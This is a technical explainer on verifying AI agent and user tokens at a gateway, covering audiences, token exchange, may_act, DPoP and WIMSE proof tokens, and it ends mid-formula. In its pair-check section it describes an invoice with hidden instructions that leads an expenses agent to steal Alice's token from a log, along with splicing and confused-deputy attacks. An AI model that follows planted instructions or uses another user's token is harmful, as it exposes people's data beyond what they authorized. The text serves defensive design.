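Anthropic lists five checks for a gateway that receives this token:

1. The signature matches one of Anthropic's published keys, with ES256 as the only permitted algorithm.
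2. The issuer is exactly the one shown, including the `/agents` path.
3. The audience is the address that the company registered for its gateway.
4. The token hasn't expired, with up to 60 seconds allowed for clock differences.
5. The subject is one of the company's own agents.

A library won't do the subject check, because it has no record of which agents belong to the company. The check would be easy to leave out, since in ordinary use a gateway without it still admits the company's own agents and rejects forged or expired tokens.

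But a stranger who also uses Claude Tag could register https://gateway.example.com in his own account. His agents would then present tokens with a genuine Anthropic signature and the correct issuer and audience. Anthropic's console tests a new connection by sending the gateway a token for a reserved test agent and expecting a success status. Unless the gateway checked subjects, it would accept the stranger's test token and complete his setup. Checking the audience helps even less with Amazon's cloud, AWS, because every customer's tokens for it have the same `aud`, `sts.amazonaws.com`.

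Anthropic describes two ways to write the subject rule. The stricter rule lists the full subject of each of the company's agents. The list must be updated when someone deletes and recreates a Slack channel, because this creates an agent with a new ID. It must also include the company's own test agent, which should get a success status but no access to anything. The looser rule accepts any subject that begins with the company's prefix, here `wimse://identity.anthropic.com/org/org_A1/agent/`, or any token whose `tenant` is `org_A1`. It admits every agent in the company, including agents in channels that people create later. A prefix that ended at `org_A1` would also match an organization called `org_A12`.

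Other platforms need a similar rule. In Microsoft's agent platform, every token has a tenant ID in its `tid` claim, and Microsoft tells services that receive these tokens to check the tenant boundary as well as the issuer, audience and expiry.

A list of exact subjects is safe only if the issuer never gives an old identifier to a new agent. If the company deleted "expenses-agent" and someone later registered a different program under that name, the new program would inherit the old one's permissions. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), an exploratory draft whose editors work at companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes identifiers that are opaque and never reassigned. Under the draft, an administrator configures trust in a platform once. The authorization server then doesn't reject an agent just because it is new, and the server's own policy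 determines what the agent may do. This avoids listing every agent, but it makes the policy more important because unknown agents get that far. For a gateway in front of expense reports, the exact list seems worth the trouble unless channels change every week.

Claude Tag's tokens last ten minutes, and nobody can revoke them early. Anthropic offers neither a revocation list nor an introspection service. If an administrator removes the gateway from the console at 09:03, Claude stops using it at once, but a token issued at 09:00 remains valid until 09:10, and a gateway that allows for clock differences may accept it until 09:11. If the company keeps a list of exact allowed subjects, it can block the agent sooner by deleting it from the list, which stops the agent's next request even though its token is still valid.

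Claude also reuses one token for about five minutes of requests to the same gateway. Some systems remember each `jti` and treat a repeat as a replay, in which someone has copied the token and sent it again. With Claude Tag, that rule would reject every request after the first in each five-minute period. A repeated `jti` is normal when a client reuses a bearer token, so the gateway would need proof of possession to distinguish the agent from a thief. Claude requests a new token early if the gateway returns a 401 status. The gateway should therefore return 403 when the token is valid but the agent lacks permission, to avoid unnecessary token requests.

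The token may include the IDs of the Slack workspace and channel, but it contains nothing about the person who made the request. If Alice asks Claude for her March reports in a channel with twenty colleagues, the token looks the same as it would if one of them had asked, so the gateway still needs a user assertion to apply her permissions.

### Which user tokens should a gateway accept?

For almost every gateway, the right user assertion is an access token with the gateway as its audience. The expenses agent only passes the token to the gateway and shouldn't try to read it, as Microsoft explains of clients in general.

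The gateway should reject an access token issued for another service, even if the token clearly identifies Alice. Developers sometimes send a token for Microsoft Graph, the service behind Office 365 mail and files, because their application already has one. That token has the wrong audience, and Microsoft warns that tokens for its own services can use a special format that doesn't validate as a JWT.

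An ID token is signed and describes the user, but its audience is the application that Alice signed in to, so the gateway should reject it. In Microsoft Q&A's *Can I use auth token from one Azure AD app to allow access to another app?*, a Microsoft employee answers no, because an application should reject any ID token whose audience is not its own ID. Every application that uses the company login gets an ID token for Alice when she signs in. If the gateway accepted any ID token from login.example.com, the operator of the lunch-ordering application could send Alice's token to the gateway and pass as her.

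A gateway that is effectively part of the application Alice signed in to is an exception. In *Cross App Access (ID-JAG)*, a guide for agentgateway, which is a gateway for AI agents, the gateway accepts an ID token with the audience `agent-client`. It then uses the `agent-client` registration itself to exchange that token at the identity provider, the server that manages users' logins. So the ID token is for the gateway's own registration, and the gateway still rejects ID tokens for other applications.

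The exchange in that guide produces an identity assertion grant, or ID-JAG, which is useful when different organizations run the login server and the service. Suppose an outside company runs the expense service and has its own authorization server. That server has no reason to accept the employer's access tokens. The process has two steps:

1. The gateway sends Alice's ID token to her employer's identity provider and receives an ID-JAG. This is a signed statement about Alice, addressed to the outside company's authorization server.
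2. The gateway sends the ID-JAG to that authorization server and receives an access token for the expense service.

The gateway needs a client registration with each organization. The ID-JAG is only an intermediate step, and the expense service should never accept it in place of the access token. The gateway should also refuse an ID-JAG that an agent presents as a user assertion, unless the gateway also runs the authorization server to which the ID-JAG is addressed. In that case, it should first exchange the ID-JAG for an access token.

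agentgateway's demonstration uses one Keycloak server as both the identity provider and the outside authorization server. That is convenient for a test but makes the tokens easier to confuse, since one issuer makes the ID token, the ID-JAG and the access token. A gateway then has to distinguish them by type and audience. The type may not be where the developer expects it. In the demonstration, the access token has a `typ` claim of "Bearer" among its other claims, separate from any `typ` in the header.

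### The right audience during an exchange

When the agent exchanges Alice's token for one addressed to the gateway before calling it, the login server must check the audience of her original token. In the production system that Kumar and colleagues describe, that audience must be the agent's own client ID. They call checking for the gateway instead "the single most common misconfiguration".

The mistake is understandable because the purpose of the exchange is to reach the gateway, but it makes every correct exchange fail. Two obvious fixes create worse problems. Issuing AT1 with the gateway as its audience lets the exchange succeed, but it also lets the agent skip the exchange and send AT1 straight to the gateway, where the request may look as if it came from Alice alone. Turning off the audience check means that any program that has received a token for Alice, such as the lunch application,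 could try to exchange it for one that works at the gateway.

Microsoft Entra has a similar rule for its on-behalf-of flow, in which a service exchanges a user's token for another token to call a second service. The first token's `aud` must identify the service requesting the exchange. If a client sends that service a token for Microsoft Graph, the service can't exchange it and should reject it.

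The rule changes slightly for AI agents. In Entra, each agent identity is the child of a parent registration called an agent identity blueprint. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* calls the user's token Tc and the agent's token T1. The blueprint presents its own credential, specifies which child agent it wants a token for, and receives T1. The child agent then sends T1 and Tc to Entra in one request. The `client_id` in this request is the child's, but the audience of Tc must be the blueprint's client ID, or Entra returns the error AADSTS50013. A server that required `aud` to equal `client_id` would therefore reject every valid request.

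T1 has a different audience, Entra's own token-exchange service. Entra connects T1 to the agent through two other claims. The `azp` claim, which identifies the client that obtained the token, must be the blueprint, and `sub` must point to the child agent making the request. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), from a site that tracks changes to the Entra documentation, shows that Microsoft's old text incorrectly gave the blueprint's client ID as the audience of both tokens. The corrected text dates from August 11, 2026, so T1 checks based on an earlier copy may need revising.

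Sometimes the gateway performs the exchange. Tyk, an API gateway, can send the user's incoming token to Entra and identify itself with its own application ID. Under Entra's rule, the user's token then needs the gateway's application as its audience, which would be wrong in the system Kumar and colleagues describe. What matters in each case is who redeems the token:

| System | Who exchanges the user's token | Audience of the user's token |
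|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | the agent | the agent's client ID |
| Entra, ordinary service | the service that received it | that service's application ID |
| Entra, AI agent | the child agent identity | the parent blueprint's client ID |
| Tyk with Entra | the gateway | the gateway's application ID |
| agentgateway (ID token) | the gateway | the client ID that the gateway uses |
| Example in the token exchange standard | the client | the authorization server |

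The last row is the layout in the running example. It doesn't restrict which client may exchange Alice's token, so the login server has to compare the `client_id` in the token with the client making the request. If the audience were the agent's client ID, one check would cover both the audience and the client.

An agent can also authenticate to the authorization server with a signed JWT instead of a secret, and that JWT needs an audience too. The older OAuth standards allowed several audiences, including the address of the server's token endpoint. A client usually learns that address from the server's metadata, and a malicious server can publish an honest server's address as its own. The client then signs a JWT for the honest server and sends it to the malicious one. IETF's *JWT Client Auth Updates* (2026) prevents this by making the server's issuer identifier the only permitted audience.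 The IESG, which approves IETF standards, has approved the change.

For the expenses agent, this means using https://login.example.com, not https://login.example.com/token. Claude Tag has a field where an administrator can enter the authorization server's issuer identifier. If the field is empty, Claude Tag uses the token endpoint's address instead, so it is better to fill it in.

### Separate rules for each token

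Alice's access token and the agent's token have the same audience and the same type. If the gateway had one list of issuers for both, the agent could send its own token in both headers. Both copies would have a valid signature and the right audience, and the gateway might treat "expenses-agent" as the user. If a service account with that name can read everyone's reports, the agent could then read them too, with no user involved. With separate lists, the gateway immediately rejects the copy in the user header because agents.example.net isn't in `USER_ISSUERS`.

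Separate lists also catch accidental mix-ups. Claude Tag sends its agent token in the `Authorization` header, where TrueFoundry's layout puts the user's token. A gateway that accepts only user tokens there will reject Claude Tag's token until someone configures that route to accept agent tokens.

If one issuer makes both tokens, the lists can't distinguish them, so the gateway needs another rule. For example, Entra's tokens have an `idtyp` claim that distinguishes users from applications. With other issuers, the organization can ask for a separate `typ` value or signing key for agents.

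The running example has two issuers, so the rules are simple. All five tokens have the type `at+jwt`. The gateway checks the first three, depending on the design, and the login server checks the two that the agent submits for an exchange.

| Token | Accepted issuer | Audience | Type | Subject rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's token, sent to the gateway | `https://agents.example.net` | `https://gateway.example.com` | `at+jwt` | `sub` is an agent registered with the gateway |
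| Alice's token, sent to the gateway | `https://login.example.com` | `https://gateway.example.com` | `at+jwt` | `sub` is an active employee and differs from `client_id`; no `act` |
| Exchanged token, sent to the gateway | `https://login.example.com` | `https://gateway.example.com` | `at+jwt` | `sub` is an active employee; `act.iss` and `act.sub` identify a registered agent |
| Alice's token, sent for exchange | `https://login.example.com` | `https://login.example.com` | `at+jwt` | `sub` is an active employee; `client_id` is the client making the request |
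| Agent's token, sent for exchange | `https://agents.example.net` | `https://login.example.com` | `at+jwt` | `sub` is an agent registered with the login server |

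## Checking that the agent may act for this user

At 09:00 Alice asks a calendar agent to find her a free hour. The calendar agent calls the gateway with her token, but it also writes the token to a debugging log that other agents can read. At 09:04 the expenses agent is working for Bob and opens an invoice that contains hidden instructions to search the log for tokens. The expenses agent finds Alice's token and sends it to the gateway with its own agent token.

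The `verify` function accepts both tokens. The login server signed Alice's token, the gateway is its audience, and it expires in six minutes. The agent's token is also genuine. But Alice never asked the expenses agent for anything, and a gateway that only checks each token separately will return her March reports to the agent while it is working for Bob.

An authorization server can make the same mistake during a token exchange. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 write-up, points out that the server validates the user's and agent's tokens separately, and that the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong together. An attacker might find a suitable agent token in a log or keep one from an earlier job, but the easiest way to get one is for a malicious agent to sign in as itself. The server then issues a correctly signed token in which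 that agent acts for Alice. The write-up mostly covers false histories, in which nested `act` entries record handovers that never happened. A false outermost `act` is probably more dangerous, because the gateway bases its decision on it.

The gateway needs a *pair check* to establish both that this agent may act for this user and that the holder of the agent's key sent these two tokens together. A request can meet either condition without meeting the other.

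### Registries, client IDs and the `may_act` claim

A gateway can keep its own registry of permitted user-agent pairs, as TrueFoundry does with its Agent Access role. The same role lets a person use an agent and lets the agent act for that person. TrueFoundry's documentation gives an example in which everyone in the company has the role, and describes this as convenient at first but wider than most agents need. The expenses agent would then pass the registry check with any employee's token, however it got the token.

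A narrower list may not help Alice either. She uses the expenses agent for her own reports, so the registry has to permit that pair, but the entry doesn't show whether she asked for anything this morning. The registry's main strength is that an administrator can withdraw permission quickly. If the administrator deletes the pair at 09:05, the next request fails even though both tokens are still valid.

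A registry also works when one agent calls another. In TrueFoundry's example, a user, Jane, asks a planner agent to summarize her support tickets, and the planner passes the job to a research agent. Jane's token stays the same at each step, while each agent sends its own token. The gateway checks that the research agent may act for Jane and use the ticket system, regardless of the planner's permissions. This prevents a chain of agents from building up access that no single agent was given.

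Kumar and colleagues apply a similar check to service accounts. Some systems behind their gateway accept only a service account, even when a person started the request. The gateway checks that this person may use the account before attaching the account's credential. Without this check, anyone who can reach the tool could do everything the account can do.

The registry would not catch the token from the log, but the token's `client_id` is "calendar-agent", because the calendar agent obtained it. The gateway has already verified the expenses agent's own credential, so it can compare the two and refuse the request. Using `client_id` only as a cross-check is safer than using it to identify the agent.

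However, the comparison rejects some legitimate requests. If Alice signs in to a browser app that passes her token to the agent, `client_id` identifies the browser app rather than the agent. In Jane's case, it could identify the planner at most, so the research agent would fail the check. The check suits agents that obtain each user's token themselves.

The `may_act` claim states the permission directly. Jones and colleagues define it as a statement that a particular party may become the actor for the token's subject. Alice's token could include:

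```
"sub": "alice",
"may_act": {
  "iss": "https://agents.example.net",
  "sub": "expenses-agent"
}
```

The login server signs this claim along with the rest of the token, so an agent can't add or change it. In the standard, the claim is mainly for token exchange, but a gateway that receives two tokens can use it too. The claim is optional, and a server that receives it isn't required to enforce it. It has no expiry time of its own, so the permission lasts as long as the token.

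A gateway could combine these checks as follows. `LOGIN_CLIENT` is a table that gives each agent's client ID at login.example.com:

```
def check_pair(user, agent):
    user_id = (user["iss"], user["sub"])
    agent_id = (agent["iss"], agent["sub"])
    require(agent_id in PERMITTED_AGENTS.get(user_id, set()))
    if "may_act" in user:
        named = user["may_act"]
        require((named.get("iss"), named.get("sub")) == agent_id)
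    else:
        require(user["client_id"] == LOGIN_CLIENT[agent_id])
```

If `check_pair` fails, the gateway should return a 403 status. TrueFoundry does this and explains in the message whether the user or the agent lacked access.

All these methods check only whether the agent may act for the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that OAuth delegation, including `may_act`, makes this check when the server issues the token. Delegation doesn't restrict combinations of permitted actions, so an agent that may read documents and send email can mail a confidential document to an outsider.

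### When a failed match produces an ordinary user token

If there is a mismatch, a server that enforces `may_act` can either refuse the exchange or issue a token that omits the agent. The second option is dangerous if the gateway isn't prepared for it.

Ping Identity's *Securing AI agents with PingOne using delegation and least privilege* shows how this can happen. PingOne is the company's login service, and the guide's example is a banking chatbot. When a customer signs in through the agent, PingOne puts the agent's client ID in the `may_act` claim of the customer's token. During the exchange, PingOne fills in the new token's `act` claim with a rule that amounts to this:

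```
may_act.sub == actor_token.client_id ? may_act : null
```

PingOne copies `may_act` into `act` if the IDs match and leaves `act` empty otherwise. A separate rule copies the customer's name into `sub` without any comparison. The guide recommends checking whether the IDs match when a delegation token has no `act`, so a mismatch can evidently produce such a token.

If login.example.com used these rules and the expenses agent tried to exchange the token from the log, the match would fail, and the new token would have "alice" as its subject, the gateway as its audience and no `act`. It would look like a token from Alice calling the gateway herself. Without `act`, nothing in the token would show that an agent was involved, and a gateway that accepted it would apply all of Alice's permissions within the token's scope.

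The guide's sample gateway configuration wouldn't catch this, because it has no filter that requires `act`. It checks with PingOne that the token is active and requires a scope called `test`. Ping Identity calls the configuration simple and suggests adding finer access control. But a developer who copied it could have a working demonstration and never notice the gap, because every legitimate request has an `act` claim.

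The gateway should therefore require `act` on every route where it expects exchanged tokens from agents. If people and agents share a route, the gateway can check `client_id` and, when the client is a registered agent, require either an `act` claim or a separate agent credential. It would be even better if the authorization server refused mismatched exchanges.

Ping's comparison also leaves out the issuer. This is safe when PingOne issues both tokens, but the running example has two issuers, so `check_pair` compares `iss` and `sub` together.

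### Can the audience link the tokens?

Kumar and colleagues require the user's token to have the agent's client ID as its audience before an exchange. Ayesha Dissanayaka proposed a more general rule on the OAuth working group's mailing list that the `aud` of the user's token must match the `sub` of the agent's token. If the user's token in the log had "calendar-agent" as its audience, the `sub` of the expenses agent's token wouldn't match it, and the exchange would fail.

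Chiradeep (2026), who had reported the splicing attack to the list, agreed with the rule but raised several difficulties. A large agent may run as many instances, so the user's token might name "agent-x-service" while the agent's token names "agent-x-instance-47", and the server then has to know which instances belong to which service. A token with three agents in its audience would match any of them, and the server can't make the comparison if the token has no audience.

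The most serious problem arises before the exchange. The calendar agent holds Alice's token legitimately and could ask the server for a new one with the expenses agent as its audience. If the server issued it without checking whether Alice permits this, the later match would succeed even though the token should not have been issued. Chiradeep therefore wants servers to enforce `aud`, which identifies the agent that should receive the token, together with `may_act`, which identifies the agent that may act for the user.

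Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services objected to making such rules mandatory. Agents often choose their helpers while they work, so the server can't know every future audience in advance, and whether to allow an exchange depends on the risks of each deployment. Chiradeep accepted this for the complicated cases and asked only that the standards describe the attacks, since developers who have never heard of them won't check for them. Lombardo's objection is strongest for open networks of agents. A company with a dozen registered agents knows them all, so it can apply the strict rule.

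In the running example, the `aud` of Alice's token never identifies the agent, so the login server and the gateway have to compare `client_id` or `may_act` instead.

### Binding a token to the agent's key

Every check so far has compared names, so an outsider who copies both Alice's token and the expenses agent's token will pass. To stop this, the gateway needs proof that the sender holds the agent's private key.

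DPoP, the standard by Fett and colleagues, can provide this for Alice's token. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes the claims involved. When the expenses agent requests the token, the login server adds a thumbprint, which is a hash of the agent's public key:

```
"sub": "alice",
"client_id": "expenses-agent",
"cnf": {"jkt": "(thumbprint of the agent's public key)"}
```

For each call to the gateway, the agent signs a fresh proof that contains the HTTP method, the address and an `ath` claim, which is a hash of Alice's access token. The gateway checks the signature, compares the key's thumbprint with `cnf.jkt`, and compares `ath` with a hash of the token it received. If the calendar agent had used DPoP, the expenses agent could not have used the copy of Alice's token in the log.

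Mutual TLS gets a similar result from the encrypted connection. Ordinary TLS requires only the server to prove its identity with a certificate, but mutual TLS also requires the agent to present one and prove that it has the matching private key. The token contains a hash of the agent's certificate in `cnf` under the name `x5t#S256`, and the gateway checks that it matches the certificate used for the connection. The agent doesn't need to sign each request, but the check is harder if a load balancer in front of the gateway ends the TLS connection. The load balancer then has to pass the certificate to the gateway in a header, and it must delete any such header that arrives from outside.

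Either method binds one token to a key. To link the two tokens, the gateway can require the same key in the `cnf` claims of Alice's token and the agent's token. The sender can then use a single proof to show that it holds the key for both.

Under McGuinness's expired draft, *OAuth Actor Profile*, an exchanged token's top-level `cnf` claim must also identify the key of the party that presents the token. For Alice's exchanged token, that party is the expenses agent, which is named in the outermost `act`.

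When an exchange installs a new presenter, the draft requires the server to check the new agent's proof, but doesn't require proof for the key to which the old token was bound. That makes sense for an honest handover, because the new agent can't have the old agent's private key. But it also means that an agent with a stolen DPoP-bound token might be able to exchange it for one bound to its own key. The only check that can prevent this is the one the draft requires on whether the new agent may act for the user.

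### Building a Workload Proof Token

The Workload Proof Token (WPT) can cover both identities with one signature. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026), an IETF working-group draft, defines it. WIMSE stands for Workload Identity in Multi System Environments. The current version of the draft, 02, is dated August 27, 2026, and is still a work in progress.

The agent starts with a Workload Identity Token, or WIT, which takes the place of its bearer token. A companion draft, IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), defines this token for use in application protocols and a matching certificate for use in TLS. The WIT names the agent and contains its public key:

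```
{
  "iss": "https://agents.example.net",
  "sub": "wimse://agents.example.net/expenses-agent",
  "exp": 1775124000,
  "cnf": {
    "jwk": {
      "kty": "OKP",
      "crv": "Ed25519",
      "alg": "EdDSA",
      "x": "(the agent's public key)"
    }
  }
}
```

At 09:01 the agent is ready to request Alice's March reports. It builds the WPT in four steps:

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the WIT, exactly as it will appear in the request, and encodes the hash in base64url. This gives a string of 43 characters for the `wth` claim.
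2. It does the same for Alice's token, which goes in a header of its own. The draft doesn't fix the header's name, so this example uses `User-Assertion`. The hash goes in the `oth` claim ("other tokens") under the header's name in lower case.
3. It adds the address of the request without the part after the question mark, an expiry time one minute away and a random serial number.
4. It signs the result with the private key that matches the public key in the WIT.

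The finished WPT has this header and these claims:

```
Header:
{"alg": "EdDSA", "typ": "wpt+jwt"}

Claims:
{
  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com/reports",
  "exp": 1775120520,
  "jti": "(128 random bits in base64url)",
  "wth": "(hash of the WIT)",
  "oth": {"user-assertion": "(hash of Alice's token)"}
}
```

The agent then sends all three tokens:

```
GET /reports?month=2026-03 HTTP/1.1
Host: gateway.example.com
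Workload-Identity-Token: (the WIT)
Authorization: WPT (the WPT)
User-Assertion: (Alice's token)
```

A request can also contain a transaction token, which carries the user's identity and the context of a request from one service to the next. The token's hash goes in a separate claim, `tth`.

The gateway verifies the WIT first because it needs the public key inside to check the WPT's signature. It then checks the WPT's signature, type, audience and expiry time, and recomputes each hash from the tokens it received. If somebody has replaced Alice's token with Bob's, the `oth` hash won't match. The gateway must reject a WPT with an `oth` entry that it doesn't understand. When authorizing the request, it must also ignore any token that the hashes don't cover. So if `oth` has no entry for `User-Assertion`, the gateway has no user identity it can rely on and should refuse the request.

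The example WIT in the draft has no audience, since the agent may present it to many services. The gateway therefore checks the audience of the WPT. It must take its own address from its configuration, not from the request's `Host` header, because an attacker could set that header to match a WPT made for another server. `verify` would also need a separate entry for WITs, which have the type `wit+jwt`.

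### The change to access tokens in August 2026

The WPT layout has changed since the spring. The draft's previous version, 01, put the user's access token in the `Authorization` header and the token's hash in an `ath` claim, as DPoP does. Version 02 removed `ath` and moved the WPT into the `Authorization` header.

| | Version 01, March 2026 | Version 02, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Header for the WPT | `Workload-Proof-Token` | `Authorization`, with the scheme `WPT` |
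| Header for the user's access token | `Authorization`, with the scheme `Bearer` | a separate header |
| Claim with the access token's hash | `ath` | `oth` |
| Status code for an invalid WPT | 400 | 401 |

A request can have only one `Authorization` header with one set of credentials, so a request with a WPT can no longer carry a bearer token there, as Campbell and Schwenkschuster intend. Version 01 let a service accept both bearer tokens and WITs as proof of the caller's identity during a changeover. Version 02 forbids the service from using a bearer token in the same request to identify the caller, because anyone who steals the token can use it. A token that only identifies the user is still allowed if it has its own header and the WPT includes its hash.

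Requests can fail in confusing ways when the client and gateway use different versions. A gateway built for version 02 won't find a WPT in the old header. If a client moves the WPT to the new header but keeps the `ath` claim, the gateway ignores `ath` as an unknown claim and finds no hash for Alice's token.

The change also conflicts with the Model Context Protocol, which requires an access token in the `Authorization` header of every request, and with TrueFoundry's layout, which puts the user's token there. Neither can use version 02 unchanged. For an MCP gateway, an exchanged token bound to the agent's key seems the better choice for now, if the clients support it.

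A WPT covers the path `/reports` but not the query string `?month=2026-03`, the request body or the HTTP method. A malicious proxy between the agent and the gateway could change the month, or turn the `GET` into a `DELETE`, and every hash would still match. A DPoP proof at least includes the method.

Someone who copies the whole request can also send it again until the WPT expires. Campbell and Schwenkschuster recommend that the gateway record each `jti` and reject repeats. The agent can make a new WPT for each request, so this doesn't cause the trouble it would with Claude Tag's reusable tokens. But if the gateway runs on several machines that don't share their records, an attacker can send the copy to a machine that has no record of it. The draft also forbids software from logging WPTs by default.

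### Detecting a removed credential

A proxy can also remove a credential. If it deletes the agent's header from a request in TrueFoundry's layout, the gateway treats the request as an ordinary one from Alice and skips the pair check. If it deletes Alice's token instead, a poorly designed gateway may fall back on the agent's own account, which might have access to everyone's reports.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Credential Verification for Workload and Agentic Systems*, propose a way to detect this. Their June 2026 draft is an individual submission and work in progress. It covers requests with several kinds of credentials, such as tokens, certificates and API keys. The agent sends an ordered list of the credentials along with two values. The *request binding* is a hash of things like the method, the address and security-related headers. The *set digest* is a hash of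 each credential's type and identifier, in order. Jiang and colleagues haven't settled on an encoding, but for Alice's request the values could look like this:

```
entries:
  1. workload identity token, jti 5c20e8
  2. OAuth access token,      jti 7f3a91

request-binding = SHA-256(GET, https://gateway.example.com/reports?month=2026-03)
set-digest      = SHA-256(entry 1, entry 2)
```

If a proxy removes Alice's token and its entry, the gateway computes a digest over the one remaining entry, and the result doesn't match the digest in the request. The proxy could replace an unsigned digest with the digest of the shorter list. If the agent signs the digest, the proxy can't produce a valid replacement, so the gateway can distinguish a request that never had a user token from one that lost it on the way.

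The draft describes a signature over only the set digest. An agent should probably also sign the request binding, because otherwise a proxy could attach the signed set to a different request and compute a new binding for it.

A proxy could also remove the list, the digest, the signature and everything else except Alice's token. The request would then look as if Alice had sent it herself. The gateway can detect this only if it already knows which credentials to expect. The draft provides for a list of expected credential types for each kind of request. If a credential of an expected type is missing, the gateway treats its absence as an unresolved result, not as permission to continue.

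A WPT already gives some of this protection. If a proxy removes Alice's token, the hash in `oth` no longer matches any header, so the gateway rejects the request. A gateway that requires WPTs on its agent routes therefore gains little from a set digest when each request contains only an agent credential and a user token. The digest is more useful when requests also contain certificates or credentials sent by reference.

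### Alice's token in a request for Bob

A valid WPT wouldn't have stopped the expenses agent from using the token it found in the log. The agent holds its own private key and chooses which tokens to hash, so it can sign a WPT over a stolen token as easily as over one that Alice gave it. The gateway can use the WPT to identify who combined the tokens, but not to check whether the agent was allowed to combine them.

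The table compares four attacks. It assumes that Alice and Bob both use the expenses agent, and that the attacker never has another party's private key.

| Attack | Registry | `client_id` or `may_act` | DPoP-bound user token | WPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expenses agent copies Alice's token from the calendar agent's log | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| An outsider copies Alice's token and the expenses agent's token | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
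| A proxy replaces Alice's token with Bob's during a request | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| The expenses agent uses a token that Alice gave it, but for Bob's request | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The last attack needs no theft. Alice asks the expenses agent for her March reports at 09:00, and the agent keeps her token in memory. At 09:04 Bob asks the same agent for "the March reports", and it uses Alice's token. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) explains that key-based methods can't detect this because proof of possession limits who can use an authority but doesn't require that the authority come from the request the program is now serving. Every credential is valid, but the agent is a confused deputy because Bob's request causes it to use Alice's access to reports he has no right to see.

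A user's earlier consent can support a standing permission for an agent to act, but it doesn't show that the user approved a particular request. In Ping's example, a company's customers agree once that its digital assistants may act for them, and by default PingOne asks them again after 180 days.

The agent's developer can reduce the risk by running each user's job in a separate process and deleting the token when the job ends. Another option is to keep user tokens away from agents. For interactive logins, Kumar and colleagues' gateway stores the user's token itself and gives the client only a session handle, a random string that identifies the stored token. A leaked handle may still work at the gateway, but it won't work at other services.

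For sensitive actions, the gateway can require a record of the job. The splicing write-up recommends a server-side ledger of delegations that a service can check incoming tokens against. Alice's expenses app could record at 09:00 that she asked the expenses agent to read her March reports, and the gateway could refuse any request that the entry doesn't cover. When Bob starts a job, the app would create an entry under his name, and the gateway would reject Alice's token in any request for that job. The agent must not be able to create or edit these entries, or choose which job a request belongs to. The app therefore has to start a separate agent process for each job, with a key that the gateway can match to the job's entry.

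## The order of checks before policy evaluation

The gateway has to verify both tokens and check the pair before it acts on any name in the request. The following procedure is for a route that requires an agent credential and a user assertion in separate headers:

1. Delete any header that only the gateway may set, such as `X-Verified-User`.
2. Look up the route in the gateway's configuration to find which credentials it requires.
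3. Refuse the request if a required credential is missing, appears twice or is in the wrong place.
4. Verify the agent credential.
5. Verify the user assertion.
6. Run the pair check.
7. Check whether an issuer has revoked either token, and whether the agent and the user are still active.
8. Build an identity record from verified claims only.
9. Send the record and the requested action to the policy engine, and forward the request only if the engine allows it.

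In simplified Python, using `verify` and `check_pair` from the earlier sections:

```
GATEWAY_ONLY = ["X-Verified-User", "X-Verified-Agent"]

def handle(request):
    for name in GATEWAY_ONLY:                          # step 1
        request.headers.delete_all(name)
    route = find_route(request.method, request.path)   # step 2
    tokens = read_tokens(request, route.required)      # step 3

    agent = verify(tokens["agent"], AGENT_ISSUERS)     # step 4
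    user = verify(tokens["user"], USER_ISSUERS)        # step 5
    check_pair(user, agent)                            # step 6

    check_not_suspended(user, agent)                   # step 7
    results = [token_status(agent), token_status(user)]
    if "invalid" in results:
        refuse(401)
    if "indeterminate" in results:
        refuse(503)

    identity = {                                       # step 8
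        "user": (user["iss"], user["sub"]),
        "agent": (agent["iss"], agent["sub"]),
        "expires": min(user["exp"], agent["exp"]),
    }
    answer = ask_policy(identity, request)             # step 9
    if answer == "deny":
        refuse(403)
    if answer != "allow":
        refuse(503)
    forward(request, identity)
```

The `refuse` function logs the failure, sends the status code and stops. A job that runs under the agent's identity alone skips steps 5 and 6, and its identity record has no user. With an exchanged token, steps 4 and 5 become one call to `verify`, but the gateway still has to require `act` and look up the pair.

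`verify` already checks that the agent and the user are on the gateway's own lists. The gateway may refresh those lists only every few minutes, so step 7 looks for more recent changes.

### Preparing the request

Services behind a gateway often read the user's name from a header that the gateway adds. Suppose an agent runs a nightly job with no user and includes `X-Verified-User: bob` in its request. The gateway sets `X-Verified-Agent` but has no user to put in `X-Verified-User`, so the agent's false value would reach the service unless step 1 deleted it. The deletion should ignore case and also cover `X_Verified_User`, because some web frameworks treat hyphens and underscores in header names as the same.

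This deletion can easily happen too late. agentgateway's *Policy processing order* lists 14 filters that run in a fixed order after the gateway selects a route. The call to an outside policy engine is fifth, and the filter that modifies headers is twelfth. A developer who used that filter to delete `X-Verified-User` would protect the service, but the policy engine would already have received the false header. agentgateway also has a phase before route selection, in which a transformation filter could delete the header in time.

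In step 2, the route's configuration should determine which credentials the gateway requires. The agent header is optional in TrueFoundry's layout, so a thief with only Alice's token could skip the pair check by leaving the header out. If the configuration requires both credentials for `GET /reports`, the gateway refuses the thief's request. The gateway should also refuse any path that has no entry in the configuration.

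Step 3 catches duplicates because two programs may read them differently. If a request has two `Authorization` headers, the gateway might verify the first while the service behind it uses the second.

A developer who follows the wrong instructions can also put a credential in the wrong header. TrueFoundry documents a second scheme in which the agent's token goes in `Authorization` and the user's in `X-TFY-User-Token`. An agent written for that scheme would put its own token where the first scheme expects Alice's. The gateway shouldn't guess what the sender meant and swap the tokens. If it can't detect the mistake in step 3, the separate issuer lists will let it do so in step 5.

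### Which parts of the order are necessary?

The gateway accepts a request only if every check passes, so swapping two independent checks can't change which requests it accepts. Suppose the agent token and the user token in Alice's request have both expired. The gateway refuses the request in either order, and logs whichever token it checks first as expired. Steps 4 and 5 are therefore interchangeable if the route requires both tokens and neither check uses the other's result.

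Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, express this formally in a specification for gateways between agents and applications. If p₁ to pₙ are the checks on a request r, then:

```
Allow(r) = p₁(r) and p₂(r) and ... and pₙ(r)
i*       = min { i : pᵢ(r) is false }
```

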